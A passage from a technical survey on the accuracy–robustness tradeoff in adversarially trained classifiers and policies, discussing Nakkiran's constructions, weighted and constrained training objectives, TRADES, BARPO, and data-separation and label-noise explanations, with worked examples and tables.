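A linear classifier that gives $A$ and $B$ label 2 must also give label 2 to every point on the segment between them. That segment passes only 0.2 above $C$, although $A$ and $B$ themselves are at distance 1 from it. For linear classifiers, 0.2 plays the role that the distance $d$ played on the line, with the same three cases:

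| Attack radius | Lowest robust error of a linear classifier | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| from 0.1 to just below 0.2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| from 0.2 to just below 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At radius 0.15, for instance, a horizontal line at height −0.07 correctly classifies $A$ and $B$ under every perturbation within that radius, as well as the unperturbed $C$. In all three ranges a large enough network can robustly memorise the points, so the tradeoff in the last row arises only because the classifier is restricted to straight lines.

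Adding capacity doesn't always reduce the accuracy lost to robustness, because it can improve clean accuracy well before it improves robustness. At radius 0.4, if the class contains only the two constant answers, "label 1" and "label 2", then answering "label 2" gives both the lowest clean error and the lowest robust error, each 1/3, so there is no tradeoff. Extending the class to all linear classifiers lowers the best clean error to zero but leaves the best robust error at 1/3, and achieving that robust error now means giving up 1/3 in clean accuracy. Extending the class again to include the bump network removes this loss.

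### Nakkiran's two constructions

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proposes this mechanism to explain the tradeoff in practice. Nakkiran asks whether robust classifiers may have to be more complex, setting aside the possibility that they are hard to find because they need more data or computing time to learn. Two constructions, both for a distribution rather than a training set, show that they may have to be.

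In the simpler construction, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of $n$ input coordinates equals the label with probability 0.51 and its negative with probability 0.49, independently of the others. The sum of many coordinates therefore predicts the label much better than a single coordinate, which is barely better than chance. The table lists the approximate errors of four classifiers for $n=40{,}000$ and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5, calculated from these definitions. Each classifier predicts the sign of the quantity in the first column.

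| Quantity | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | 49% | 49% |
| Sum of three coordinates | 48.5% | 86.7% |
| Sum of all coordinates | 0.003% | 100% |
| Sum of all coordinates after rounding | 0.003% | 0.003% |

When the label is +1, the full sum averages 800 with a standard deviation of about 200, so it rarely has the wrong sign. But an attacker who lowers every coordinate by 0.5 reduces the sum by 20,000. Random noise of the same size in each coordinate mostly cancels out, so the error rises only from 0.003% on clean inputs to about 0.006%.

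The first three classifiers in the table are linear. Among linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, using a single coordinate gives the lowest robust error. Minimising robust error in this class therefore lowers accuracy by about 49 percentage points. The last classifier is nonlinear and first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of −1 and 1. This undoes any change of less than 1, so the attack has no effect.

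This extra complexity is modest. At radius 0.5, a ReLU network can do the rounding with

$$\max(0,2x+1)-\max(0,2x-1)-1,$$

which equals 1 whenever $x\ge 0.5$ and −1 whenever $x\le -0.5$. One hidden layer with two neurons per coordinate is enough to remove the tradeoff.

Nakkiran also proves a quantitative tradeoff for the linear classifiers with weights 0 or 1. For some $\gamma>0$ that depends on the radius but not on $n$,

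$$\text{robust error}+(\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\ge 1 .$$

The proof bounds a classifier's clean error and robust accuracy in terms of $k$, the number of coordinates it uses. The clean error is at least $0.49^k$, because all $k$ coordinates may be wrong at once. The robust accuracy is at most $e^{-\delta^2k/2}$, where $\delta$ is the radius minus the average product of a coordinate and the label. Both bounds shrink exponentially in $k$, so the robust accuracy is at most the clean error raised to a fixed power $\gamma$. The proof takes the average product to be 0.01, but it is $0.51-0.49=0.02$, so the result holds for radii above 0.02, not 0.01. With this correction, $\gamma$ is about 0.16 at radius 0.5, and a clean error of 1% implies a robust error of at least 52%. The table suggests that the actual robust error is much higher.

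The tradeoff also appears on a training set of, say, 1,000 examples from this distribution. Suppose a linear classifier $\operatorname{sign}(\sum_j w_jx^{(j)})$ classifies every clean example correctly and withstands attacks on a share $p$ of them. Then its score multiplied by the label and divided by $\sum_j|w_j|$ is above 0 on every example and above 0.5 on the share $p$, so the average over the training set is above $0.5p$.

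That average is also at most the largest average, in absolute value, of a single coordinate times the label. With 1,000 examples, these averages almost certainly stay below 0.25 for all 40,000 coordinates, so $p$ is below one half. A one-coordinate classifier stays correct under attack on more than half of the examples if its coordinate matches the label on more than half of them. Every linear classifier with the lowest robust error therefore misclassifies some clean examples. The full sum classifies every clean example correctly on about 97% of such training sets, and whenever it does, the linear class has a tradeoff.

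Rounding is only a small addition to a linear classifier, but Nakkiran's other construction shows that the gap in complexity between an accurate classifier and a robust one can be enormous. The input contains a string $z$ of $n$ random bits, and the label is $g(z)$ for some function $g$ that no algorithm can predict noticeably better than chance without exponential time. (A function chosen at random has a good chance of being this hard.) One extra coordinate equals $\varepsilon$ if the label is 1, and 0 if the label is 0. Without an attack, a classifier can read that coordinate and make no mistakes. But an attacker with radius $\varepsilon$ can erase the difference, and the classifier must then compute $g(z)$.

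Every classifier that runs faster than exponential time thus has robust error close to one half or higher. A slow classifier that rounds the bits and computes $g$ has robust error zero for any radius below one half. The most robust fast classifiers are also wrong on about half of the unaltered inputs. To withstand an attack, a classifier must answer correctly for both values of the extra coordinate. With that coordinate fixed at either value, a fast classifier can be correct on only about half of the strings. If it withstands attacks on half of the strings, those are nearly all the strings it gets right at either value, so it is wrong on almost all the others even without an attack. Among fast classifiers, robustness therefore lowers accuracy by close to 50 percentage points.

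On a training set, however, two examples with different labels have different bit strings, so they differ by at least 1 in some coordinate. A bump network can robustly memorise any $N$ such examples at a radius below one half. This takes on the order of $Nn$ non-zero parameters, because the network only has to store the labels of those $N$ strings rather than compute $g$ on all $2^n$. A class of networks can therefore have no tradeoff on its training data and a severe one on new inputs.

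Ordinary training doesn't favour a robust boundary even if the class contains one, so a trained network's lack of robustness doesn't show that it lacks capacity. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) describes an experiment with three ReLU networks, two with two layers of 100 or 1,000 neurons and one with four layers of 100. After ordinary training on a two-class problem, all three had much simpler decision boundaries than robustness required, and a nearest-neighbour rule was far more robust. The paper also points out that a complicated boundary needn't require a class with a high VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. "More complex" in Nakkiran's sense therefore depends on which simple class we compare against.

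### Why smooth losses usually have a tradeoff

A tradeoff in errors needs some conflict in the data or some limit on the class, but a tradeoff in a smooth loss such as cross-entropy can arise under much weaker conditions. If the bi-level solution $\theta_o$ lies strictly inside the parameter box and the clean loss has a non-zero gradient there, a short step against the gradient gives another network in the class with a lower clean loss. So $\theta_o$ doesn't have the lowest clean loss in the class, and the accuracy cost is positive. The step must also raise the robust loss, because $\theta_o$ has the lowest clean loss in $S$.

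How likely is a zero gradient? If $\theta_o$ is an isolated minimum of the robust loss, that loss alone fixes its position. With $K$ parameters, all $K$ derivatives of the clean loss would have to be zero at a point that we found without using the clean loss. Unless the problem has some special structure, that would be a coincidence. This is a heuristic rather than a theorem, but a small network shows how it works. Let its score be

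$$f(x)=x+2\max(0,x)+b,$$

where we train only $b$, between −1 and 1. The data are a negative point at −3 and a positive point at 1, and the radius is 0.5. The slope is 1 at the negative point and 3 at the positive one, so the same change in the input does more damage to the positive point.

Without an attack, the scores are $b-3$ and $b+3$. The margins are $3-b$ and $3+b$, which always sum to 6, so average cross-entropy is lowest when they are equal, at $b=0$. The attacker can reduce the negative point's margin by 0.5 and the positive point's by 1.5, leaving $2.5-b$ and $1.5+b$. These are equal at $b=0.5$, the only minimiser of the robust loss.

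| Bias $b$ | Clean cross-entropy | Robust cross-entropy | Clean mistakes | Robust mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0486 | 0.1402 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0543 | 0.1269 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks robustly memorise the data, so there is no tradeoff in errors. There is a tradeoff in cross-entropy, because optimising for robustness raises the clean cross-entropy by 0.0057. Cross-entropy continues to fall as margins grow, even after every answer is correct, and an attack changes which margin is most important to increase. The general bound allows an increase of up to $0.1269-0.0486=0.0783$, about fourteen times the actual one.

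Symmetry can make the gradient vanish without any coincidence. If we replace the score with $x+b$ and put the points at −3 and 3, the attacker reduces both margins by 0.5. The clean and robust losses then have the same minimiser, $b=0$, so there is no tradeoff. Real images are unlikely to have such an exact symmetry, though a network may have a symmetry that affects some of its parameters.

Flat directions in $S$ weaken the argument more. If $S$ is an $s$-dimensional surface, the upper level picks the point on it with the lowest clean loss. If that point is inside the surface, the clean derivative is zero in $s$ directions, so only the remaining $K-s$ derivatives would have to vanish by chance. When the lower level counts mistakes, Proposition 5.1 gives a $K$-dimensional region. If the bi-level solution lies inside that region, the clean gradient there must be zero, and the argument gives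 no reason to expect a tradeoff.

The clean derivative is also zero in any direction that rescales a ReLU neuron's weights without changing the network's output. Reordering the neurons does not affect the argument, because each reordered copy of an isolated minimum has the same losses and a gradient of the same size.

The parameter box causes a different problem. Suppose a minimiser of robust cross-entropy robustly memorises the data. If it lay strictly inside the box, scaling up its logits would lower the robust loss further, which is impossible at a minimum. The minimiser therefore lies on the boundary, where a non-zero clean gradient may only mean that the clean loss would fall further outside the box. This happened in the earlier single-weight example, where both losses were lowest at the largest allowed value, $w=10$. The margin loss has the same problem whenever its lowest robust value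 is negative, because scaling up the network then lowers the robust loss further.

The argument still works for individual parameters. Only some of them need to be at their limits, and if the clean loss has a non-zero derivative at $\theta_o$ with respect to any other parameter, moving that parameter alone can lower the clean loss. A large network would need special structure for all of these derivatives to be zero. In the example with slopes 1 and 3, the slopes were fixed, but moving the bias was enough to lower the clean loss.

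A non-zero derivative implies a tradeoff, but not necessarily a large one. Near a minimum of the clean loss, the excess loss is roughly the squared gradient divided by twice the curvature. At $b=0.5$ the gradient is 0.023 and the curvature is 0.049, which gives 0.0055, close to the true excess loss of 0.0057. For a network that robustly memorises its training set by a wide margin, the excess clean cross-entropy may be positive for nearly every choice of data but too small to measure.

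## Weighted objectives and other ways to solve the problem

The bi-level problem is hard to solve directly because, for deep networks, nobody can list the robust solution set $S$ or even test whether a given network belongs to it. The test requires the network's exact robust loss and the lowest robust loss in the class. Gao and colleagues call the problem "in general difficult to solve".

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) explains why finding the worst-case attack is harder than training the network. A network usually has more parameters than it needs to fit the data, and gradient descent tends to work well in that case. The search for the worst change to an image has far fewer variables, and the loss isn't concave in them, so gradient ascent may stop well short of the maximum. A weak attack makes a network's robust loss look too low, while incomplete training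 leaves the true robust loss too high, so the loss measured at the end of training can be above or below the minimum that defines $S$.

### Adding a little clean loss

A common way round this is to train on a single objective,

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\; R(\theta)+\lambda C(\theta),$$

where $\lambda>0$ is now a small weight, not the separation between data points. The attacker's task doesn't change, because the clean loss doesn't depend on the attack.

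Proposition 5.3 of Gao and colleagues compares this with pure robust training. Let $\theta_s$ minimise $R$ and let $\theta_t$ minimise the weighted objective. Each is at least as good as the other by its own standard:

$$R(\theta_s)\le R(\theta_t),\qquad R(\theta_t)+\lambda C(\theta_t)\le R(\theta_s)+\lambda C(\theta_s).$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the robust losses and leaves $\lambda C(\theta_t)\le\lambda C(\theta_s)$. So the weighted objective gives a clean loss no higher than pure robust training does, and a robust loss no lower.

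Gao and colleagues present this as a tradeoff result and note that it holds for any data set, unlike an earlier theorem about specially designed data. It is so general because it is a weak claim. The proof uses no properties of networks or attacks, and $R$ and $C$ could be any two functions. By the same argument, a shopper who gives some weight to fuel consumption never chooses a car that uses more fuel than the one chosen by a shopper who considers only price.

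The proposition also does not give a strict gap. If some network minimises both losses, $\theta_t$ does too, and there is no tradeoff. Even then, $\theta_t$ may have a strictly lower clean loss than $\theta_s$ if $\theta_s$ is a poor choice within $S$.

The proposition also says that $\theta_s$ has at least as much robust accuracy as $\theta_t$ when the loss is the margin loss. That part relies on the faulty Theorem 4.4 and can fail, as a class of two invented networks shows. On two inputs, network P has margin losses of −5 and 1, with or without an attack. Network Q has a loss of −1.9 on both inputs under attack and −4 on both without one. Pure robust training selects P because its average loss under attack is −2, compared with −1.9 for Q, although P gets one of the two inputs wrong. With $\lambda=0.1$ the totals are −2.2 for P and −2.3 for Q, so the weighted objective selects Q, which gets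 both inputs right with or without an attack.

### Letting the weight vanish

As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the weighted objective leads to the bi-level solution, provided that we minimise it exactly. Let $\theta_\lambda$ be a minimiser at weight $\lambda$ and $\theta_o$ a bi-level solution. Since $\theta_\lambda$ does at least as well as $\theta_o$ on the weighted objective,

$$R(\theta_\lambda)-R(\theta_o)\le\lambda\big(C(\theta_o)-C(\theta_\lambda)\big).$$

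The left side can't be negative, because $\theta_o$ has the lowest robust loss in the class. So $C(\theta_\lambda)\le C(\theta_o)$ at every weight. The bracket on the right is also at most the accuracy cost, because $C(\theta_\lambda)$ is at least the lowest clean loss in the class. Hence

$$0\le R(\theta_\lambda)-\min_\Theta R\le\lambda\times\text{accuracy cost}.$$

The parameters stay in a bounded box, so for any sequence of weights that falls to zero, some subsequence of the minimisers converges to a limit $\bar\theta$ in that box. By continuity, $\bar\theta$ has the lowest robust loss and therefore belongs to $S$, and its clean loss is at most $C(\theta_o)$. No network in $S$ has a lower clean loss than $\theta_o$, so $\bar\theta$ solves the bi-level problem. Every such limit is a solution, though different subsequences may have different limits.

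The bound implies that every positive weight gives an exact bi-level solution when the drop in accuracy is zero. If $R$ and $C$ are errors on $N$ training examples, any positive weight below $1/N$ is small enough to give one, because robust error changes in steps of $1/N$ and the bound is less than one step.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, defined the same solution three years before Gao and colleagues. They plot a curve of the best combinations of clean and robust loss that an architecture can reach. One end of the curve is the robust-loss minimiser with the lowest clean loss. Training on robust loss alone may miss this point, so they approximate it by giving the clean loss a very small weight. They compare architectures by the accuracy given up for robustness, measured as the difference in clean loss between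 the two ends of the curve.

Real training doesn't reach exact minimisers, and then a smaller weight isn't always better. If a network's weighted objective is within $\eta$ of the minimum, the same algebra gives only

$$C(\theta)\le C(\theta_o)+\eta/\lambda.$$

With $\eta=0.01$, the slack in clean loss is 0.1 at $\lambda=0.1$ but 10 at $\lambda=0.001$, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. The training error $\eta$ would have to shrink faster than the weight $\lambda$, and nobody knows how to ensure that for a deep network.

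### What a small step away from the robust minimum buys

Take a single parameter $\theta$ between −1 and 2, with

$$R(\theta)=1+\theta^2,\qquad C(\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2.$$

Robust loss is lowest at $\theta=0$, where the clean loss is 0.5. Clean loss is lowest at $\theta=1$, where it is zero, so at $\theta=0$ it is 0.5 above its minimum. Setting the derivative of $R+\lambda C$ to zero gives $\theta=\lambda/(2+\lambda)$. The table compares this point with $\theta=0$, the bi-level solution.

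| Weight $\lambda$ | $\theta$ | Clean loss saved | Robust loss added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.0465 | 0.0023 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.000025 |

At $\lambda=0.1$, clean loss falls by about twenty times as much as robust loss rises, and at $\lambda=0.01$ by about two hundred times as much. At a smooth minimum inside the box, robust loss has zero slope, so a small step of length $t$ raises it in proportion to $t^2$. Clean loss usually has a slope there, so the same step can reduce it in proportion to $t$. Small steps can therefore reduce clean loss by much more than they raise robust loss, but strict priority forbids them. Gao and colleagues' retraining experiment fits this pattern, although it may not have started from a minimum.

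Deng and colleagues apply a similar expansion at the other end of the curve. When the radius $\varepsilon$ is small and the loss is smooth with a single well-defined minimum, adversarial training moves the best parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. Clean loss has zero slope at its minimum, so it rises roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. The one-bias network of the previous section, with slopes 1 and 3, shows this scaling. Its clean cross-entropy rises by 0.0014 at radius 0.25 and by 0.0057 at radius 0.5, about four times as much.

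A worst-case loss may have a kink where two attacks tie for worst and moving the parameter to weaken one strengthens the other. If the robust loss above is replaced with $R(\theta)=1+|\theta|$, a step of length $t$ from 0 towards 1 adds $t$ to the robust loss and reduces the clean loss by only $t-t^2/2$. A small rise in robust loss therefore no longer brings a much larger fall in clean loss. The minimiser of $R+\lambda C$ stays at $\theta=0$ for every weight $\lambda$ up to 1, so minimising the weighted objective gives the bi-level solution exactly, without $\lambda$ having to tend to zero.

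With many parameters, robust loss may have a kink in some directions and be smooth in others. A small step can still lower clean loss by much more than it raises robust loss if clean loss slopes downward in some direction where robust loss has no slope. The edge of the parameter box can act like a kink, since robust loss may rise at a steady rate as we move inwards from a minimum there.

### TRADES and the meaning of its weight

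Zhang and colleagues base TRADES on a split of the robust error,

$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

The boundary error is the difference between the other two errors. It comes from inputs the model classifies correctly but an allowed change can push across the decision boundary.

Suppose we could minimise clean error plus $\beta$ times boundary error. At $\beta=1$ this sum is the robust error. For $\beta$ between 0 and 1 it equals $\beta$ times the robust error plus $1-\beta$ times the clean error, which is the earlier weighted objective with $\lambda=(1-\beta)/\beta$. Minimising the sum with $\beta$ slightly below 1 therefore approximates the bi-level problem.

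When $\beta$ is above 1, the objective weights boundary error more heavily than clean error. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary error. If its clean error is 50%, it has a lower objective value than a classifier with no clean error and 10% boundary error when $\beta$ exceeds 5, even though its robust error is five times as high.

TRADES itself uses a surrogate loss $L$, such as cross-entropy, in place of the errors:

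$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

(Zhang and colleagues write $1/\lambda$ for $\beta$.) The second term penalises changes in output under attack. It doesn't use the label, so unlabelled pictures can help estimate it. With surrogates, the conversion between $\beta$ and $\lambda$ no longer holds, and $\beta=1$ is no longer a special case. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that an objective of this kind leads to an upper bound on how far a classifier's robust error exceeds the lowest possible clean error. They describe the extension to more classes as heuristic.

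They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at several weights, with a radius of 0.031, and attacked the test images with 20 gradient steps.

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

At the end of the weight range where clean accuracy is highest, giving up 1.75 points of it gains 11.18 points of robust accuracy. At the other end, giving up 0.39 points of robust accuracy gains 1.18 points of clean accuracy. Smooth losses would produce this pattern, in which the first step away from either end gains more of one accuracy than it loses of the other. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, moving across the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

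With a larger network and $\beta=1$, TRADES reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues, trained on robust loss alone, reached 87.30% and 47.04%. So some of the accuracy lost in ordinary adversarial training brought no gain in robustness, at least against this attack. But TRADES doesn't solve the bi-level problem, because raising $\beta$ without limit leads towards constant outputs rather than the most accurate network in $S$.

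### Bounding one loss while minimising the other

A weight is an awkward way to state what one wants, because nobody knows in advance how accurate a network $\lambda=0.1$ will produce. Robey instead sets a limit $c$ on the clean loss and looks for the most robust network within it:

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta} R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\theta)\le c.$$

On CIFAR-10, with 18- and 50-layer networks, raising the limit lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy. Robey notes that the theory also covers the reverse problem of minimising $C$ subject to $R(\theta)\le r$. This is the bi-level problem if $r$ is the lowest robust loss in the class.

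A limit on one error can select a network that no weighted sum would select. Suppose a class contains three networks with clean errors of 4%, 5% and 6% and robust errors of 60%, 55% and 41%, respectively. If robust error may be at most 55%, the second network has the lowest clean error. But for it to minimise $R+\lambda C$, $\lambda$ would have to be both above 14, to beat the third network, and below 5, to beat the first.

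To solve the constrained problem, Robey turns it into a search for the right weight. Over a training set $T$, the dual problem is

$$\max_{\mu\ge0}\;\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\; R_T(\theta)+\mu\big(C_T(\theta)-c\big).$$

For a fixed multiplier $\mu$, the inner problem is again the weighted objective. Solving the outer problem means raising $\mu$ while the clean loss is above its limit and lowering $\mu$ while the loss is below that limit, with $\mu$ never going below zero.

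Robey's guarantee is that solutions of this sample problem are, with high probability, nearly optimal for the distribution and nearly within the limit. Robey argues that the usual theory for a weighted sum is weaker, because it covers the total but not each loss separately. The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The class is rich enough that, for any weighted average of two networks' outputs, some third network comes within $\alpha$ of it.
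- Some network satisfies the limit with room to spare, by more than $M\alpha$, where $M$ bounds how fast the loss can change with the output.
- Average losses on the training set are close to their expected values, for the clean and the robust loss alike.

The first assumption deals with cases like the middle network above. If the loss is convex in the output, averaging two networks' outputs gives a clean loss and a robust loss that are each no higher than the average of the two networks' losses. A rich enough class of networks therefore contains a single network that does almost as well, so weighted objectives can miss little of the achievable tradeoff.

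The second assumption fails for the bi-level problem, because no network has a robust loss below the minimum. In the smooth one-parameter example, if the robust loss may exceed its minimum by at most $\tau$, the solution is $\theta=\sqrt\tau$ and the multiplier on the robust loss has to be $(1-\sqrt\tau)/(2\sqrt\tau)$. The multiplier is 4.5 for $\tau=0.01$ and 49.5 for $\tau=0.0001$, and at $\tau=0$ no finite multiplier works. The guarantee applies if the tolerance is large enough, but only to a relaxed problem. A tolerance of 0.01 already moves the solution outside $S$ and lowers the clean loss from 0.5 to 0.405.

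The guarantee also leaves the worst attack hard to find. Instead of searching for the worst change, Robey proposes drawing changes at random, with a probability that rises with the loss they cause. In theory, the best distribution gives the same average loss as the worst change, but an algorithm can only sample from an approximation to that distribution.

### Recent methods with two levels

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, study a reinforcement learning setting where theory predicts no tradeoff but one appears in training. An agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total reward, or return. An adversary slightly alters what the agent observes. Li and colleagues assume that no allowed alteration changes which action is best. A single policy then earns the highest return both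 with and without the adversary, so robustness requires no loss of return when the adversary is absent, just as a classifier without the tradeoff would lose no accuracy.

They nevertheless found that training against the strongest adversary reduced policies' attack-free return by 32% to 72% on four simulated robot tasks. They attribute this to the search for a good policy, not to a conflict between the goals. The strongest adversary adds valleys to the landscape that gradient methods must cross, and policies get stuck at points that are robust but have low return. In a small example with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended at such a point.

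Their method, BARPO, trains the policy at the upper level against a different adversary at the lower level. This adversary picks the alteration that most changes the policy's action probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, instead of the one that most reduces the return. Compared with training against the strongest adversary, this raised the return without attack by about 75%, 104%, 156% and 113% on the four tasks. It raised the return under the worst of six attacks by about 4%, 173%, 209% and 61%. The full version adds the ordinary objective with a weight. The table gives the full version's returns, without attack and then under the worst attack.

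| Task | Ordinary training | Strongest adversary | Full BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 2101 / 1001 | 3684 / 1340 |
| Walker2d | 4662 / 336 | 2095 / 1270 | 4732 / 2699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 1412 / 1079 | 4837 / 3181 |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 1709 / 1648 | 5024 / 2825 |

This bi-level problem differs from Gao and colleagues' in that its lower level chooses an attack and it doesn't restrict the choice of policy to the most robust policies. But if the assumption about best actions holds in these tasks, the entire loss of return after adversarial training was avoidable.

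Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, come closer in form, with a min–max problem on each level. They address classifiers that do badly on small groups within the data. The lower level fits the network's last linear layer to the training data under the least favourable weighting of the groups. The upper level selects the earlier layers, and settings such as how far the group weights may differ from equal, to minimise the worst group's loss on held-out data. So the upper level tunes the kind of robustness, whereas in Gao and colleagues' problem it selects among equally robust networks.

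Shen and colleagues enforce the lower level by adding a penalty to the upper objective. The penalty is a multiple of the gap between the current layer's worst-case loss and the lowest loss that any layer could achieve against the current group weights. This gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the layer and the weights are both optimal. In Gao and colleagues' problem, the first term of the gap would be $R(\theta)$ and the second would depend only on the attack, so the penalty would amount to the weighted objective again, with $\lambda$ equal to one over the penalty's multiplier. A gap of zero would prove that a network belongs to $S$, but for a deep network the gap may never reach zero. In the two-by-two game that Gao and colleagues use to show why the order of moves matters, it can't fall below one half.

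Shen and colleagues keep their lower-level problem tractable by fitting only the last layer, and the same restriction would simplify Gao and colleagues' problem. With the earlier layers fixed, cross-entropy is convex in the last layer's weights at every altered input. The maximum over those inputs is also convex, so $R$ and $C$ are convex and $S$ is a convex set. Solvers for convex bi-level problems could then find the most accurate network in $S$, if someone could compute the worst attacks. But the fixed layers would limit how robust that network could be.

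## Why the tradeoff persists on new data

A network can come close to robustly memorising its training images and still make many more mistakes on new ones than an ordinary network does. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). The robust methods used an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.031, and the attack was ten steps of projected gradient descent. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with robust training accuracy calculated from the gaps they report.

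| Training method | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Robust, training images | Robust, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00 | 93.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Weighted sum of clean and robust loss | 99.90 | 85.11 | 75.84 | 39.58 |
| Adversarial training | 99.84 | 83.51 | 93.45 | 43.51 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 98.93 | 84.46 | 91.23 | 48.58 |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.16 points on the training images but by 10.3 points on the test images. The weighted-sum network in the table was trained with the smallest weight on robust loss that Yang and colleagues tried, and its clean test accuracy was still 8.7 points below that of ordinary training. All three robust networks already classify at least 98.9% of the unaltered training images correctly, so if the upper level of the bi-level problem counts clean training mistakes, there are almost none left to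 correct.

### How far apart the classes are

The tradeoff may persist because images from different classes lie too close together for any classifier to be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring the separation between classes in four data sets, both within the training set and between test and training images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains larger photographs from some of ImageNet's classes. The last column gives the attack radius divided by half the training separation. Robust memorisation is possible when this ratio is below 1.

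| Data set | Usual radius | Separation, training set | Separation, test to training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.29 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.06 |

The SVHN figure leaves out two duplicate images with different labels and one very noisy image, from a training set of 73,257. Restricted ImageNet has three such pairs and two noisy images. With the duplicates included, the separation is zero, and no classifier can fit every label even without an attack. This affects only a few images.

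Dong and colleagues could not reach high robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 32/255. Twice that radius is 0.251, which is more than the dataset's minimum separation of 0.212, so the balls around at least two differently labelled images overlap and exact robust memorisation is impossible. But one overlapping pair forces only one robust mistake in 50,000, so the minimum separation alone doesn't explain why training fell so far short.

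Yang and colleagues also apply the nearest-point rule to all possible images instead of only the training images. They prove that if any two possible images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, the rule has zero clean error and zero robust error on the whole distribution at any radius below $r$. It works for the same reason that it robustly memorises a training set.

Using it would require knowing every image that could occur in each class. Suppose negative inputs can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.6 and positive ones anywhere from 0.8 to 1, with a radius of 0.05. A threshold at 0.7 is perfect. If the training set contains only 0.1 and 0.9, the nearest-point rule puts the threshold at 0.5, which robustly memorises both points but misclassifies new negative inputs between 0.5 and 0.6. A test input at 0.55 is 0.35 from the positive training point, far more than twice the radius, but it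 is even further from the negative one. The test-to-training distances in the table can't rule this out, because they don't measure how close a test image is to training images with its own label.

The measurements show that overlapping balls can't account for the ten points lost on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the distribution. They also draw the stronger conclusion that the tradeoff is not intrinsic to image classification, which assumes that the measured images are representative of all possible ones.

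"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" attributes part of the loss in accuracy to poor generalisation and tests this with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean test accuracy of TRADES at $\beta=3$ from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust test accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 85.55% to 86.43% and robust accuracy from 46.63% to 49.01%. Some of the loss was therefore avoidable, but the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy was still 7.4 points below that of an ordinary network trained with dropout.

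### Mislabelled and rare training images

In other experiments, the drop in clean accuracy already appears on the training set. *How benign is benign overfitting?* reports these clean accuracies for a 50-layer residual network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, apparently on CIFAR-10.

| $\ell_2$ radius | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98 | 95.25 | 4.73 |
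| 0.25 | 97.23 | 92.77 | 4.46 |
| 1 | 86.03 | 81.62 | 4.41 |

From radius 0 to radius 1, training accuracy falls by 13.95 points and test accuracy by 13.63, so the gap between them hardly changes. In the $\ell_\infty$ experiment of Yang and colleagues, it grew from 6.2 points to 16.3. We can't tell from their separation measurements whether a larger network could have avoided the training loss here, because two CIFAR-10 images that are 0.212 apart in $\ell_\infty$ may be anywhere from 0.212 to about 12 apart in $\ell_2$, and robust memorisation at radius 1 requires a distance of more than 2.

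The paper's explanation is that robust training leaves some mislabelled and unusual images unfitted. Some of the training mistakes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were images with plainly wrong labels. Ordinary training had fitted all of these labels, while adversarial training and TRADES had fitted none. In a further test, 15% of the MNIST training images were given random labels. An ordinary network fitted the whole set, but an adversarially trained one got 997 images wrong, 994 of which had randomised labels. Those 994 are only about 11% of the 9,000 randomised labels, so the network still fitted most of the noise.

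A theorem in the paper shows why fitting wrong labels harms robustness. Suppose new images fall equally often into 100 small balls of radius $\rho$, each containing images of one class, and 1% of the training labels are flipped. With about 92,000 training images, there is at least a 99% chance that every ball contains a training image with a flipped label. Any two points in a ball are at most $2\rho$ apart, so a change of at most $2\rho$ to any new image can then fool a classifier that fits all the training labels, even if its clean error is close to zero.

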